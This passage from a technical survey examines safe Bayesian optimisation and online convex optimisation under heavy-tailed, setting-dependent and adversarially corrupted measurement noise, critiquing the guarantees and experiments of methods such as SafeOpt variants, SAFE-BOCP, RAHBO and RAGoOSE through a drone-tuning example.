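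The engineer can close this gap by fixing the number of rounds $T$ in advance and replacing $\nu$ by $\nu/T$ in each round. All errors then stay within their bounds with probability at least $1-\nu$, and when they do, every interval in the run is valid. For 200 rounds, the last round needs about 36,000 simulated errors instead of 171. This still takes little computation, but the bounds grow. For sensor A, with its normal errors, the typical bound in the last round rises from 2.9 to 4.3 standard deviations. For sensor B, with its Student-t errors, it rises from about 4.6 to about 28.

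### The width at a repeated setting

Suppose the drone flies $n$ times at one setting with $k(x,x) = 1$, and every simulated bound equals $\bar e$. The largest eigenvalue of $K_n$ is then $n$, the posterior variance is $\rho^2/(n+\rho^2)$, and the half-width of the interval is

$$\left(B + \frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\rho^2}}\;\bar e\sqrt n\right)\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{n+\rho^2}} = \frac{B\rho}{\sqrt{n+\rho^2}} + \bar e\,\frac{n}{n+\rho^2}.$$

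The first term shrinks to zero as the drone keeps flying, but the second approaches $\bar e$. The interval's half-width therefore never falls below the noise bound, the same limit that applies to arbitrary errors of size $\bar e$. The method assumes full knowledge of the noise distribution, including its mean, but the multiplier does not account for errors cancelling.

The table shows the noise part of the half-width for normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\rho = 0.1$. The last column repeats the values for the product bound with $R = 0.1$ from the section on bounded noise.

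| Readings at one setting | Simulated bounds | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The middle column rises because later rounds use more simulated errors, and the largest error tends to grow with the number of draws. For sensor B with the same standard deviation, the values are about 0.6 to 0.7. The drone's typical safety margin was below 0.1, so even with normal noise the method could have certified almost nothing beyond the starting set.

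If all errors lie within their bounds, the interval can be narrower. The weighted sum of errors is then at most $\sum_i |h_i(x)|\,\bar e_i$, which is the worst-case term of Reed and colleagues with a separate limit for each reading. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never larger than the noise part of the interval that Tokmak and colleagues use. The two are equal when all readings are taken at a single setting and have equal bounds, so the floor on the interval's width remains.

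### Does the algorithm finish?

The optimality half of the theorem has the same form as in SafeOpt. The algorithm finishes by a round $t^*$ that satisfies $t^* \ge C\,\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}$, where $C$ depends on the accuracy $\epsilon$ and the number of reachable settings, and $\gamma_t$ is the information capacity of the readings up to round $t$. Tokmak and colleagues say that $t^*$ is finite only if $\beta_t$ grows no faster than $\sqrt t$. They do not prove that $\beta_t$ meets this condition, and they note that it grows faster under some noise models. In their robot experiment, $\beta_t$ stays within this rate for 200 rounds, from which they infer that $t^*$ is finite.

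The inference fails because $\beta_t$ growing at the rate $\sqrt t$ is already too fast. If $\beta_t^2$ is at least $c\,t$ for some constant $c$, the condition requires $1 \ge Cc\,\gamma_t$. Since $\gamma_t$ never falls as $t$ increases, a condition that fails at the start fails in every later round. By the formula for $\beta_t$, $\beta_t^2$ grows at least in proportion to $t$ unless the noise is negligible. If the noise is unbounded, as normal noise is, $\beta_t$ grows slightly faster than $\sqrt t$ because the simulated bounds keep rising, though the extra growth is too slow to see in a plot of 200 rounds.

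In the robot experiment, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the accuracy was 0.001. With these values, $C\,\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t$ exceeds $t$ by a factor of more than 100,000 in every round. By the width formula, the interval at a repeated setting extends about 0.03 to either side, while the algorithm stops only when the total width falls below 0.001. Intersecting the intervals of different rounds narrows them a little, but not enough to reach 0.001. The theorem therefore gives no finite $t^*$ for this experiment, though the safety claim does not depend on stopping.

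### Three experiments

Tokmak and colleagues first tested their algorithm on a random function of norm 1 with one tuning parameter and errors uniformly distributed between $-0.001$ and $0.001$. It found the maximiser and performed about as well as a standard safe algorithm with $R = 0.001$. The errors were so small that both algorithms had nearly perfect readings. With $\rho = 0.1$, the simulated bounds add only about 0.05 to the multiplier after 30 rounds, compared with $B = 1$.

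The second experiment is the only one with heavy tails. The errors followed a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, multiplied by $|x|/5$, so their spread increased with the setting $x$. The standard algorithm tried unsafe settings and the new one did not. However, the standard algorithm used $R = 0.00001$, while the true standard deviation at $x = 1$ is about 0.22, roughly 22,000 times as large. It therefore treated the readings as almost exact, and would have failed just as badly with normal errors of the same size. A fairer comparison would have set $R$ to at least 0.22. No finite $R$ is valid for a Student-t distribution, but this value would have shown how much the heavy tails matter on their own.

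The new algorithm was safe in this experiment partly because it was very cautious. At $x = 0.5$, a typical simulated bound is about 0.35, and repetition could not have narrowed the interval below that on either side. That is wide for a function that can only take values between $-1$ and $1$. The paper shows the result in a plot and gives no failure rates over repeated runs.

In the third experiment, the algorithm tuned a controller for a Franka Emika industrial robot arm in a physics simulator. The controller's two tuning parameters set the trade-off between tracking error and control effort. The reward was higher when the arm reached its target quickly with small inputs, and the constraint required the distance to the target to decrease sufficiently. The algorithm started from a single safe setting and ran for 200 rounds. It improved the reward and never violated the constraint, although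 the best-performing settings were close to the constraint limit. This is evidence that the algorithm can tune a realistic controller, but the noise was normally distributed, so the experiment did not test it under heavy tails.

### Simulating whole functions

A later paper, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for a norm bound by simulating the safety function as well as the noise. It assumes that the unknown function is a random combination of building blocks that the user chooses. The function can have jumps, for example if the blocks are step-shaped. In each round, the method draws random functions and random errors, then adjusts each function to pass through the readings minus the simulated errors. The interval at a setting runs from the lowest to the highest value of these functions there.

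This approach averages simulated errors instead of bounding each one. When a setting is measured repeatedly, each function's value there is roughly the average reading minus the average simulated error, so the interval keeps narrowing. This narrowing requires a small regularisation term, which the paper recommends for numerical stability. The number of functions needed rises with the size of the grid. For 1,000 grid points, one unknown function and the same $\nu$ and $\kappa$ as before, the condition requires about 21,000 functions.

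The guarantee assumes that the true function, given the readings, has the same distribution as the simulated ones. According to the paper, this distribution generally differs from the one Bayes' rule would give. The resulting probability is also an average over functions drawn from the user's model. Tokmak points out that such a guarantee, unlike a norm-based one, cannot limit the risk for one particular function. The theorem holds for each round separately, so it does not cover a whole run. In an experiment on a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, the algorithm ran for 20 rounds without a violation.

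### Linear constraints and a safe baseline

If the constraints are linear, measurements in a small safe region determine them everywhere. Safe online convex optimisation uses this. In each of $T$ rounds a player chooses a vector $x_t$ of $d$ numbers, for example the transmission powers in a communication network, subject to constraints

$$\theta_j^\top x_t \le b_j, \qquad j = 1,\dots,J.$$

The player knows the limits $b_j$ but not the vectors $\theta_j$. After each choice, the player learns the cost for that round, which an adversary may set to any convex function of $x_t$. The player also receives noisy readings of $\theta_j^\top x_t$, which the adversary cannot influence. The goal is to satisfy the constraints in every round and keep regret low compared with the best fixed choice that satisfies them.

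Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, solved this problem for sub-Gaussian noise. Their algorithm, SO-PGD, needs a baseline that is known to be safe and a known slack $\Delta$, the smallest distance between the baseline's constraint values and their limits. It works in two phases:

1. For the first $T_0$ rounds, it plays the baseline mixed with a small random vector. The slack $\Delta$ and a known limit on the length of the $\theta_j$ determine how large the random part can be without violating a constraint.
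2. It then estimates each $\theta_j$ by least squares, computes a confidence region around the estimate and keeps only the choices that satisfy the constraints for every $\theta_j$ in the region. For the remaining rounds it runs gradient descent within this smaller set.

Noise has no effect on safety in the first phase, because the algorithm does not use the readings until that phase is over. The proof therefore needs only one confidence statement, about settings that do not depend on the errors. This avoids the main difficulty of SafeOpt, where every reading can change which settings come next. However, the algorithm never uses readings from the second phase, so the certified set does not change after the first.

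SO-PGD's regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Observation Noises*, extended the result to errors with only a finite moment of order $1+a$. Their first method reuses the least-squares estimate with a wider confidence region. It is safe, but its regret bound contains a factor of $\delta^{-1/(1+a)}$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. If the variance is finite ($a=1$), reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% makes this factor about seven times as large.

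Their main algorithms reduce this factor to a power of $\ln(1/\delta)$. One, SOMM, applies the MENU approach of Shao and colleagues to constraints. It plays each random choice $\lceil 24\ln(J/\delta)\rceil$ times and makes one fit per repeat. The other, SOTM, fits once but sets extreme readings to zero. SOMM requires a bound on the moment of the errors, and SOTM requires one on the moment of the readings.

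For both algorithms, regret grows like

$$T^{\frac{1+a}{1+2a}}.$$

The exponent balances two sources of regret. Each exploration round adds a constant amount, so exploration contributes regret proportional to $T_0$. Errors in the estimated constraints exclude some good choices, which adds about $T \cdot T_0^{-a/(1+a)}$ over the whole run. The two are equal when $T_0 = T^{(1+a)/(1+2a)}$. For finite variance ($a = 1$), the exponent is 2/3, the same as for sub-Gaussian noise, so the heavier tails do not worsen the rate. The exponent rises to 0.75 for $a = 0.5$ and approaches 1 as $a$ approaches zero.

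The constraints hold in all $T$ rounds at once with high probability. The first phase satisfies them by construction, and the second satisfies them whenever the confidence regions contain the true $\theta_j$, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. The assumptions for SOMM have a gap. The paper assumes a bound on the moment of each error given the past, but the median argument needs the repeated fits to fail independently.

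The constants are also very large. For a problem with two tuning values, one constraint, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a slack of 0.1, and choices and $\theta$ of length at most 1, SOMM's theorem requires at least 25 million exploration rounds when $\delta$ = 5% and the random vectors have length 1. An online service could run that many rounds, but not a drone. The paper includes no experiments, so it is unknown how much smaller the constants could be in practice.

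Yang and colleagues list the need for prior information about the noise as a limitation and ask whether adaptive methods from heavy-tailed bandits could remove this need. Bahadur and Savage's theorem implies that, without a further assumption, such methods cannot provide the valid confidence interval that the second phase needs for safety.

### Limiting how often trials are unsafe

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumptions about the safety function, so it may have jumps and the kernel may be wrong. In exchange, their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, allows some unsafe trials. It guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the $T$ trials are unsafe. This suits problems where a bad trial is undesirable but tolerable, such as recommending a film that the user dislikes.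 It doesn't suit problems where one unsafe trial can end the experiment, such as flying a drone that might crash.

SAFE-BOCP uses SafeOpt's intervals but adjusts the multiplier after each trial, based on a running score $D_t$. The score starts below 1 and changes by

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha'),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ counts as unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a step size and $\alpha'$ is slightly below $\alpha$:

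$$\alpha' = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-D_1}{\eta}\right).$$

If $D_t$ is zero or less, the multiplier is zero, and the algorithm treats every setting with a non-negative estimate as safe. The multiplier rises with $D_t$ and is infinite when $D_t \ge 1$, in which case the algorithm treats only the starting set as safe.

With $T = 50$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\eta = 2$ and $D_1 = 0$, $\alpha'$ is about 0.28. An unsafe first trial raises the score to 1.45, so the next trial has to come from the starting set. If that trial and the following ones count as safe, the multiplier falls to 1.64, then 0.45, then zero. The algorithm is therefore cautious only briefly after an unsafe trial, and it may make up to 15 unsafe trials over the run.

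### Noise in SAFE-BOCP

With exact readings, the algorithm can see whether a trial was unsafe. With noisy readings, it counts a trial as unsafe whenever the reading falls below a positive threshold $\omega$. Zhang and colleagues assume that the errors in the safety readings are independent over rounds and that the user knows an upper limit $F^+(\omega)$ on the probability of an error of at least $\omega$. They choose the smallest $\omega$ with

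$$F^+(\omega) \le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}.$$

An unsafe trial goes uncounted only if its error is at least $\omega$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this does not happen in any of the $T$ rounds. The tails may be heavy, and the errors need not average to zero, because $F^+$ accounts for any bias. Readings that are too low only make the algorithm more cautious.

One step in the published proof is wrong, although the theorem holds. The proof reuses an argument for exact readings, where trials in the starting set never count as unsafe. With noisy readings they can, because a truly safe setting can produce a reading below $\omega$. The rate of trials counted as unsafe can then exceed $\alpha$. The theorem still holds because real violations only happen while $D_t < 1$. By the update rule, the count before the last round with $D_t < 1$ was at most $T\alpha - 1$, so the total including that round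 is at most $T\alpha$. Later trials all come from the starting set and are truly safe.

This argument requires $\alpha'$ to be non-negative, so $T\alpha$ must be at least $1+(1-D_1)/\eta$. The theorem is stated for every $\alpha > 0$, but over 30 trials $\alpha = 0.03$ allows no unsafe trials, and no algorithm that leaves the starting set can guarantee that without assumptions on $f$.

The more serious problem is that $\omega$ can be large. For 30 drone flights with $\delta$ = 5%, the probability limit is 0.17% per flight. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, $\omega$ is 0.29 for sensor A, 0.49 for sensor B, and 2.4 if the engineer knows only the variance. A drone that doesn't rotate at all has a safety value of 0.5, so with sensor B nearly every flight would count as unsafe. The score would then stay above 1, and the drone would remain in the starting set.

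The tail limit can come from recorded errors. Zhang and colleagues use an inequality that bounds the whole tail function at once from $n$ independent samples. The bound includes an allowance $\psi$ and fails with probability $e^{-2n\psi^2}$. Reaching a tail probability of 0.17% with 95% confidence takes more than 500,000 samples. But the algorithm needs only one threshold, and under the rule of Tokmak and colleagues, the largest of about 1,750 recorded errors would be a valid threshold for the same tail probability and confidence.

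The experiments on SAFE-BOCP mainly tested the effect of a wrong kernel. In a synthetic problem with exact readings, SafeOpt with a kernel that was too smooth had a violation rate above 30% for much of the run, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below 30% and found slightly better settings. In tests with noisy readings, SAFE-BOCP met its target of at most 10% unsafe trials, with 90% probability, at every noise level. It also met its target when tuning the temperature and pH of a simulated chemical reactor. SafeOpt met its target with the wrong kernel only when the noise was large, because assuming more noise widens its confidence intervals. All the noisy tests used normal errors, so they do not show how SAFE-BOCP performs when a heavy tail forces a high threshold.

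## What changes when the noise level varies from place to place?

SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP describe the measurement noise with one constant, or one tail limit, for all settings. Kirschner and Krause (2018) point out in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* that when people tune physical systems, the noise often depends on the setting. Statisticians call such noise heteroscedastic. For example, a drone with a small time constant may react more to draughts, so its peak angular speed could vary much more between flights than it would with a larger one.

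Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 when the time constant is 0.9 seconds and 1 when it is 0.6 seconds. The average of $n$ readings with standard deviation $s$ has a typical error of $s/\sqrt n$, so reaching a typical error of 0.05 takes 4 flights at 0.9 seconds and 400 at 0.6 seconds. If the engineer assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, the intervals at 0.6 seconds are far too narrow, and the engineer may certify an unsafe setting. Assuming 1 everywhere keeps the intervals valid but wastes most of the flights at 0.9 seconds.

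Using a single noise constant also makes the estimate worse, because noisy readings get the same weight as quiet ones. If two readings of the same quantity have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, their plain average has a typical error of 0.50, five times that of the quiet reading alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance keeps the error at 0.10.

### Weighted kernel regression

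Kirschner and Krause apply this weighting to the kernel estimate. They assume that, given the history and the chosen setting $x_t$, the next error is sub-Gaussian with a parameter $R(x_t)$ that may differ from setting to setting. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $R(x_1)^2, \dots, R(x_t)^2$. With their regularisation parameter set to 1, the estimate and its standard deviation are

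$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \Sigma_t)^{-1} y_{1:t}, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\Sigma_t)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

If $R(x) = \rho$ everywhere, these are the formulas from the first section. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all settings and in all rounds:

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \Big(B + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + \Sigma_t^{-1}K_t) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\,\sigma_t(x).$$

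The proof is to divide each reading, and the kernel function at its setting, by the noise level there. All the rescaled errors then have parameter 1, the estimate stays the same, and Abbasi-Yadkori's interval for constant noise applies. That interval allows settings that depend on earlier readings, so the weighted version does too, and SafeOpt could use the weighted version without changing its safety proof. By contrast, the confidence bound for changing noise variance in *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) requires settings that are independent of the errors.

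For $n$ flights at one setting with $k(x,x)=1$, the width of the weighted interval depends on $n$ and $R(x)$ only through the ratio $n/R(x)^2$, so the factor of 100 in the example is exact for this interval too. The table shows what happens after ten flights at each setting when the assumed noise level is right and when it is wrong, with $B=1$ and $\delta$ = 5%.

| Time constant | True noise level | Assumed noise level | Half-width of interval | Typical error from noise |
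|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.29 |

With normally distributed errors, the true value in the third row would fall outside the interval about 65% of the time, and the estimate would be too high in half of those cases.

### Measuring where it is quiet

Because the kernel correlates nearby settings, a reading at a quiet setting can reduce uncertainty about a noisy neighbor more than a reading at the noisy setting itself. If the kernel value between a quiet setting ($R = 0.1$) and a noisy one ($R = 1$) is 0.9, one flight at the quiet setting lowers the posterior standard deviation at the noisy one from 1 to 0.45. It takes four flights at the noisy setting to reach the same value.

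Standard algorithms do not take advantage of differences in noise level. Kirschner and Krause show this with an example in which every option exists in two versions with the same reward, one quiet and one noisy. GP-UCB looks only at the upper ends of the confidence intervals, so it does not favor the quiet version. SafeOpt has a similar weakness, because it measures where the interval is widest, and intervals shrink most slowly at noisy settings.

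Information-directed sampling, their remedy, compares what a trial may cost with what it can teach. For each setting, the algorithm computes $\Delta^+(x)$, the highest upper end of any interval minus the lower end at $x$. This is the most that $x$ could fall short of the best setting. The information from a trial is

$$I(x) = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_t(x)^2}{R(x)^2}\right),$$

and the deterministic version of the algorithm picks the setting with the smallest ratio $\Delta^+(x)^2/I(x)$. Suppose two settings both have a posterior standard deviation of 0.5. One has $\Delta^+ = 0.2$ and noise level 1, so its ratio is 0.18. The other has $\Delta^+ = 0.3$ and noise level 0.1, so its ratio is 0.03. The algorithm tries the second setting, although it looks worse, because the reading there is much more informative.

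The randomised version minimises the same ratio over probability distributions, and Kirschner and Krause prove that a distribution over at most two settings is enough. Another variant counts only the information about the setting that GP-UCB would choose. The algorithm can compute that information before the trial because the posterior standard deviation does not depend on the readings.

The experiments used linear functions of three variables, with 30 options and noise levels drawn between 0.1 and 1. Over 500 trials, the variant that targets GP-UCB's choice had lower regret than GP-UCB, even when GP-UCB used weighted estimates. The noise levels were known in advance, and there was no safety constraint. A safe explorer could restrict the choice to its safe set, and the safety proof would still hold because it depends only on the confidence intervals. The regret bound would not carry over,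 because its proof compares the algorithm with GP-UCB's choice, which may lie outside the safe set.

Knowing the noise levels can greatly improve the achievable accuracy. For linear functions with a fixed set of options, *Breaking the Total Variance Barrier* (2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds that depend on the harmonic mean of the noise variances. If half the readings have variance 0.01 and half have variance 1, the harmonic mean is about 0.02, while the ordinary mean is about 0.5. The paper leaves the case of unknown variances open.

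### Learning the noise level

An engineer rarely knows $R(x)$ beforehand. *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues, 2021) presents RAHBO, an algorithm that estimates it during the run. In each round, RAHBO measures the chosen setting $k$ times and computes the average and sample variance of the readings. It fits one Gaussian process to the averages and another to the sample variances, and uses the second to predict the noise at settings it has not tried.

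RAHBO computes its weights from the upper end of the confidence interval for the variance, capped at a known maximum, rather than from the predicted variance. It divides this value by $k$ because each data point is an average of $k$ readings. It uses the upper end because underestimating the variance would make the interval for $f$ too narrow, while overestimating it only adds trials. But RAHBO recomputes all the weights in each round, so a weight can depend on the errors it multiplies. A safe explorer could avoid this by fixing each weight before taking the corresponding readings.

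The algorithm does not simply maximise $f$. Its objective is

$$MV(x) = f(x) - \alpha R(x)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number the user chooses to express aversion to risk. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a setting with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1 scores $-0.2$, while one with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 scores 0.195. In each round, RAHBO tries the setting with the highest optimistic score, which combines the upper end of the interval for $f$ with the lower end of the interval for the variance. Makarova and colleagues prove that regret on this objective grows more slowly than the number of rounds for most common kernels.

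The theorem makes strong assumptions about the noise: the variance function has a known norm bound, the sub-Gaussian parameter equals the standard deviation, and the error of the sample variance is sub-Gaussian with a known parameter. Normal noise violates the last assumption because its sample variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, whose upper tail is only sub-exponential. The synthetic experiments nevertheless used normal noise. Uniform noise would satisfy both sub-Gaussian assumptions.

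Learning that a variance is small also takes many measurements if the engineer has to rely on a worst-case limit. Makarova and colleagues suggest assuming that the sample variance has variance $2\bar R^4/(k-1)$ everywhere, where $\bar R$ is the largest noise level. With $\bar R = 1$ and $k = 10$, the assumed standard deviation of the sample variance is 0.47, even at a setting where the true variance is 0.01. With a multiplier of 2, and ignoring information from other settings, it takes about 8,900 batches of ten readings to bring the upper bound on the variance at that setting down to 0.02.

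In practice, Makarova and colleagues fitted the model parameters to initial data and used a multiplier of 2. They compared RAHBO with GP-UCB on test functions with several equally good maxima and different noise at each. GP-UCB sampled the noisiest maximum most often, while RAHBO preferred the quieter ones. They also tuned four parameters of a simulated free-electron laser, based on measurements from the SwissFEL machine. There, RAHBO reduced the noise variance considerably but had a slightly lower mean. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) replaces the fixed number of repeats with one that depends on the estimated uncertainty. None of these methods limits the settings the algorithm may try, so they do not prevent unsafe trials, such as one that crashes a drone.

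### Safe tuning of a positioning system

*Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) combines RAHBO with GoOSE, a safe exploration method. The resulting algorithm, RAGoOSE, minimises a cost while keeping a safety measure $q(x)$ at or below a limit $c$, so the safety function is $f(x) = c - q(x)$. It models the cost, the variance of the cost and $q$ with separate Gaussian processes.

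A setting is certified if the upper end of the interval for $q$ is at most $c$. The algorithm looks for the best setting among those that are certified or might still turn out to be safe. If its choice is not certified, it instead measures a certified setting near the edge of the safe set whose measurement could extend the set toward that choice. SafeOpt, by contrast, expands the set even in directions where good performance is unlikely.

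RAGoOSE models varying noise only in the cost. It assumes constant noise in the readings of $q$, which determine safety, and König and colleagues list varying noise there as future work. If the safety readings are noisier in some regions than the constant allows, RAGoOSE has the same problem as SafeOpt with a single noise constant.

The first test used a sinusoidal cost function with three minima: one unsafe, one safe but noisy, and one safe and quiet. Noise in the safety readings had a constant standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows averages over 30 runs of 200 rounds each. CBO is an established constrained method that only weights each setting by its probability of being safe.

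| | RAGoOSE | GoOSE | CBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the chosen setting | −0.999 | −0.987 | −0.999 |
| Noise variance at the chosen setting | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Constraint violations | 0.03% | 0.07% | 7.90% |
| Optimisation time | 69 s | 28 s | 21 s |

RAGoOSE and GoOSE differ too little in safety to matter, since their rates correspond to about two and four violations in 6,000 rounds. Both model the constraint in the same way. CBO violates the constraint far more often, which shows the benefit of trying only certified settings.

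The second test used a positioning axis for semiconductor manufacturing. RAGoOSE tuned four controller parameters under a constraint on vibrations, over 100 rounds of ten measurements each. It roughly halved the average tracking error compared with the machine's automatic tuning, from 4.99 to 2.54 nanometres with $\alpha = 100$ and to 2.46 with $\alpha = 0$, but the automatic tuning had the lowest noise variance. Both versions of RAGoOSE scored about 3.38 on the mean-variance objective with $\alpha = 100$, so the experiment does not show an advantage from risk aversion. Estimating the variance raised the time per round from 1.6 to 32 seconds.

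König and colleagues do not prove a safety theorem for RAGoOSE. They support its safety with theory for its components and with experiments. The theory requires multipliers large enough for the norm bound and the noise, but they set all multipliers to 3, which they describe as a 99% confidence interval. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt runs with a multiplier of 2 often became unsafe, and intervals with this multiplier missed the function somewhere in 27% of data sets on average. A multiplier of 3 fails less often, but it does not by itself give a uniform guarantee.

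RAGoOSE did not violate the constraint in either run on the real machine. If the 200 rounds were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be about 1.5% per round.

### Varying noise in the safety readings

The weighted interval of Kirschner and Krause would close the gap in RAGoOSE if the engineer had a valid upper limit on the noise of the safety readings at each setting. The limit only affects the weight of each reading, so it can start loose and tighten as the algorithm learns. No published algorithm appears to combine this interval with a SafeOpt-type safe set and prove safety when the noise levels have to be learned.

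Tokmak and colleagues (2025) write that nobody had applied the results of Kirschner and Krause or RAHBO to safe optimisation. RAGoOSE is an exception, but the claim holds for noise in the safety readings. Tokmak and colleagues test their own algorithm on problems that include Student-t errors that grow with the setting. It simulates the noise at each setting, so its noise bounds adapt to the location, but the weights in its estimate do not because the formula for the posterior mean contains a single constant.

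This also widens the interval at quiet settings. Suppose the drone has flown nine times at a quiet setting, each with a simulated bound of 0.3, and once at a distant noisy setting with a bound of 3. The multiplier contains the square root of the sum of all squared bounds, so the one noisy flight more than triples the multiplier's noise part. With $\rho = 0.1$, the noise part of the half-width at the quiet setting is then 1.04. Dividing each reading by its own bound, as in weighted regression, would reduce it to 0.32.

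*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) studies safety constraints that an engineer can only estimate. Its survey lists two safe methods for noisy constraint readings, one by Bergmann and Graichen and one by Zhang and colleagues, and both require the noise level to be known.

### Safe on average or safe every time

So far, a setting counts as safe if the mean of its readings is non-negative. If the mean is 0.2 and individual readings are normally distributed around it with standard deviation 1, the setting is safe by this definition, but 42% of its readings are below zero.

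Whether this matters depends on the source of the variation. If the drone rotates at the same speed on every flight and only the gyroscope is inaccurate, the negative readings are harmless. If gusts of wind make the drone rotate faster on some flights, 42% of flights exceed the limit. The readings look the same in both cases, so the engineer has to know which one applies.

Some papers explicitly constrain the average. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the expected outcome to stay above a threshold in every round. Zhang and colleagues call their constraint probabilistic, but the probability refers to errors that may mislead the algorithm, and a trial is still safe if its mean is non-negative. König and colleagues constrain the mean of the safety measure in their algorithm, but in their benchmark they count a violation when a single reading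 exceeds the limit.

A constraint on each outcome requires a larger mean than a constraint on the mean alone. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (2023) handles known normal noise by shifting the threshold so that an outcome is acceptable with a probability the user chooses. *Safety by Design* (2026) assumes only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, so it needs a wider margin to cover the unknown distribution. The table gives the mean a setting must have, in multiples of its noise level. The second column allows a 5% chance of a bad outcome in one flight, and the third allows a 5% chance over all 30 flights, divided evenly among them.

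| What the engineer knows about the noise | One flight | 30 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with known standard deviation | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Sub-Gaussian with known parameter | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Only a bound on the variance | 4.4 | 24.5 |

More data cannot reduce these margins, because averaging improves the estimate of the mean but does not reduce the noise in the next flight. With a noise level of 0.1, a drone that needs 30 acceptable flights must have a mean safety value of at least 0.29 if the noise is normally distributed. If the engineer knows only the variance, the required mean is 2.4, far above the drone's maximum of 0.5.

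The calibration method in *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) rejects a fuel setting if the predicted probability of violating any of four constraints exceeds 5%. It computes the probability from a normal distribution for each constraint. The 5% limit applies to each setting, not to a whole run.

When the noise varies, a test for individual outcomes also needs a noise limit at settings the drone has never flown. The engineer would certify $x$ only if

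$$l_t(x) - c\,\bar R_t(x) \ge 0,$$

where $c$ is the factor from the table and $\bar R_t(x)$ is an upper limit on the noise level. RAHBO's second Gaussian process could supply such a limit if its assumptions hold. Its mean-variance objective cannot replace the test, because it subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. A value of $\alpha = 1.6$ gives the right margin for normal noise with standard deviation 1, but at a standard deviation of 0.1 it subtracts only 0.016 where the test requires 0.16.

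## What survives when an adversary corrupts the readings?

The noise limits in the previous section describe errors that nobody controls. A person with access to the drone's data link could instead choose the errors, and would choose the most harmful ones. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, modelled such an adversary for functions with a bounded RKHS norm. In round $t$ the algorithm receives

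$$\tilde y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t + c_t, \qquad \sum_t |c_t| \le C,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is ordinary noise, $c_t$ is the adversary's alteration and $C$ is the corruption budget. With $C = 5$, the adversary can alter one reading by 5 or fifty readings by 0.1 each. Unlike errors of size $m$ in every reading, which impose a permanent accuracy floor, a fixed budget matters less and less as readings accumulate.

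### What the adversary knows

The adversary knows $f$ and the whole history. Models differ on whether it also sees the next setting before it acts. In the 2020 model, the algorithm may draw its setting at random, and the adversary knows the probabilities but not the draw. It must choose an alteration for every possible setting in advance, and the largest of these counts against its budget. In *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022), the adversary sees the setting first. SafeOpt does not choose at random, so either adversary can predict its next setting.

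An adversary can do more damage to a randomised algorithm if it sees which option was chosen before it alters the reading. For linear functions of $d$ features whose rewards an adversary also sets, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a regret bound with a corruption term of $\sqrt d\,C$ if the budget $C$ counts the largest alteration over all options, and $dC$ if it counts only the alteration of the chosen one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) attributes some of the damage to the fact that many algorithms divide a reading by the probability of having chosen that option, so an adversary can multiply its effect by altering only readings of rarely chosen options. The paper's algorithm avoids this division and achieves regret of order $d\sqrt T + dC$ up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound's dependence on $C$.

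### Altered readings and altered settings

An adversary could also change the setting instead of the reading. If it changes the drone's time constant from 0.9 to 0.85 seconds, the sensor correctly measures a flight at a setting the engineer did not choose. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies this case and proves that, for one measure of regret, a loss proportional to the total displacement of the settings is unavoidable.

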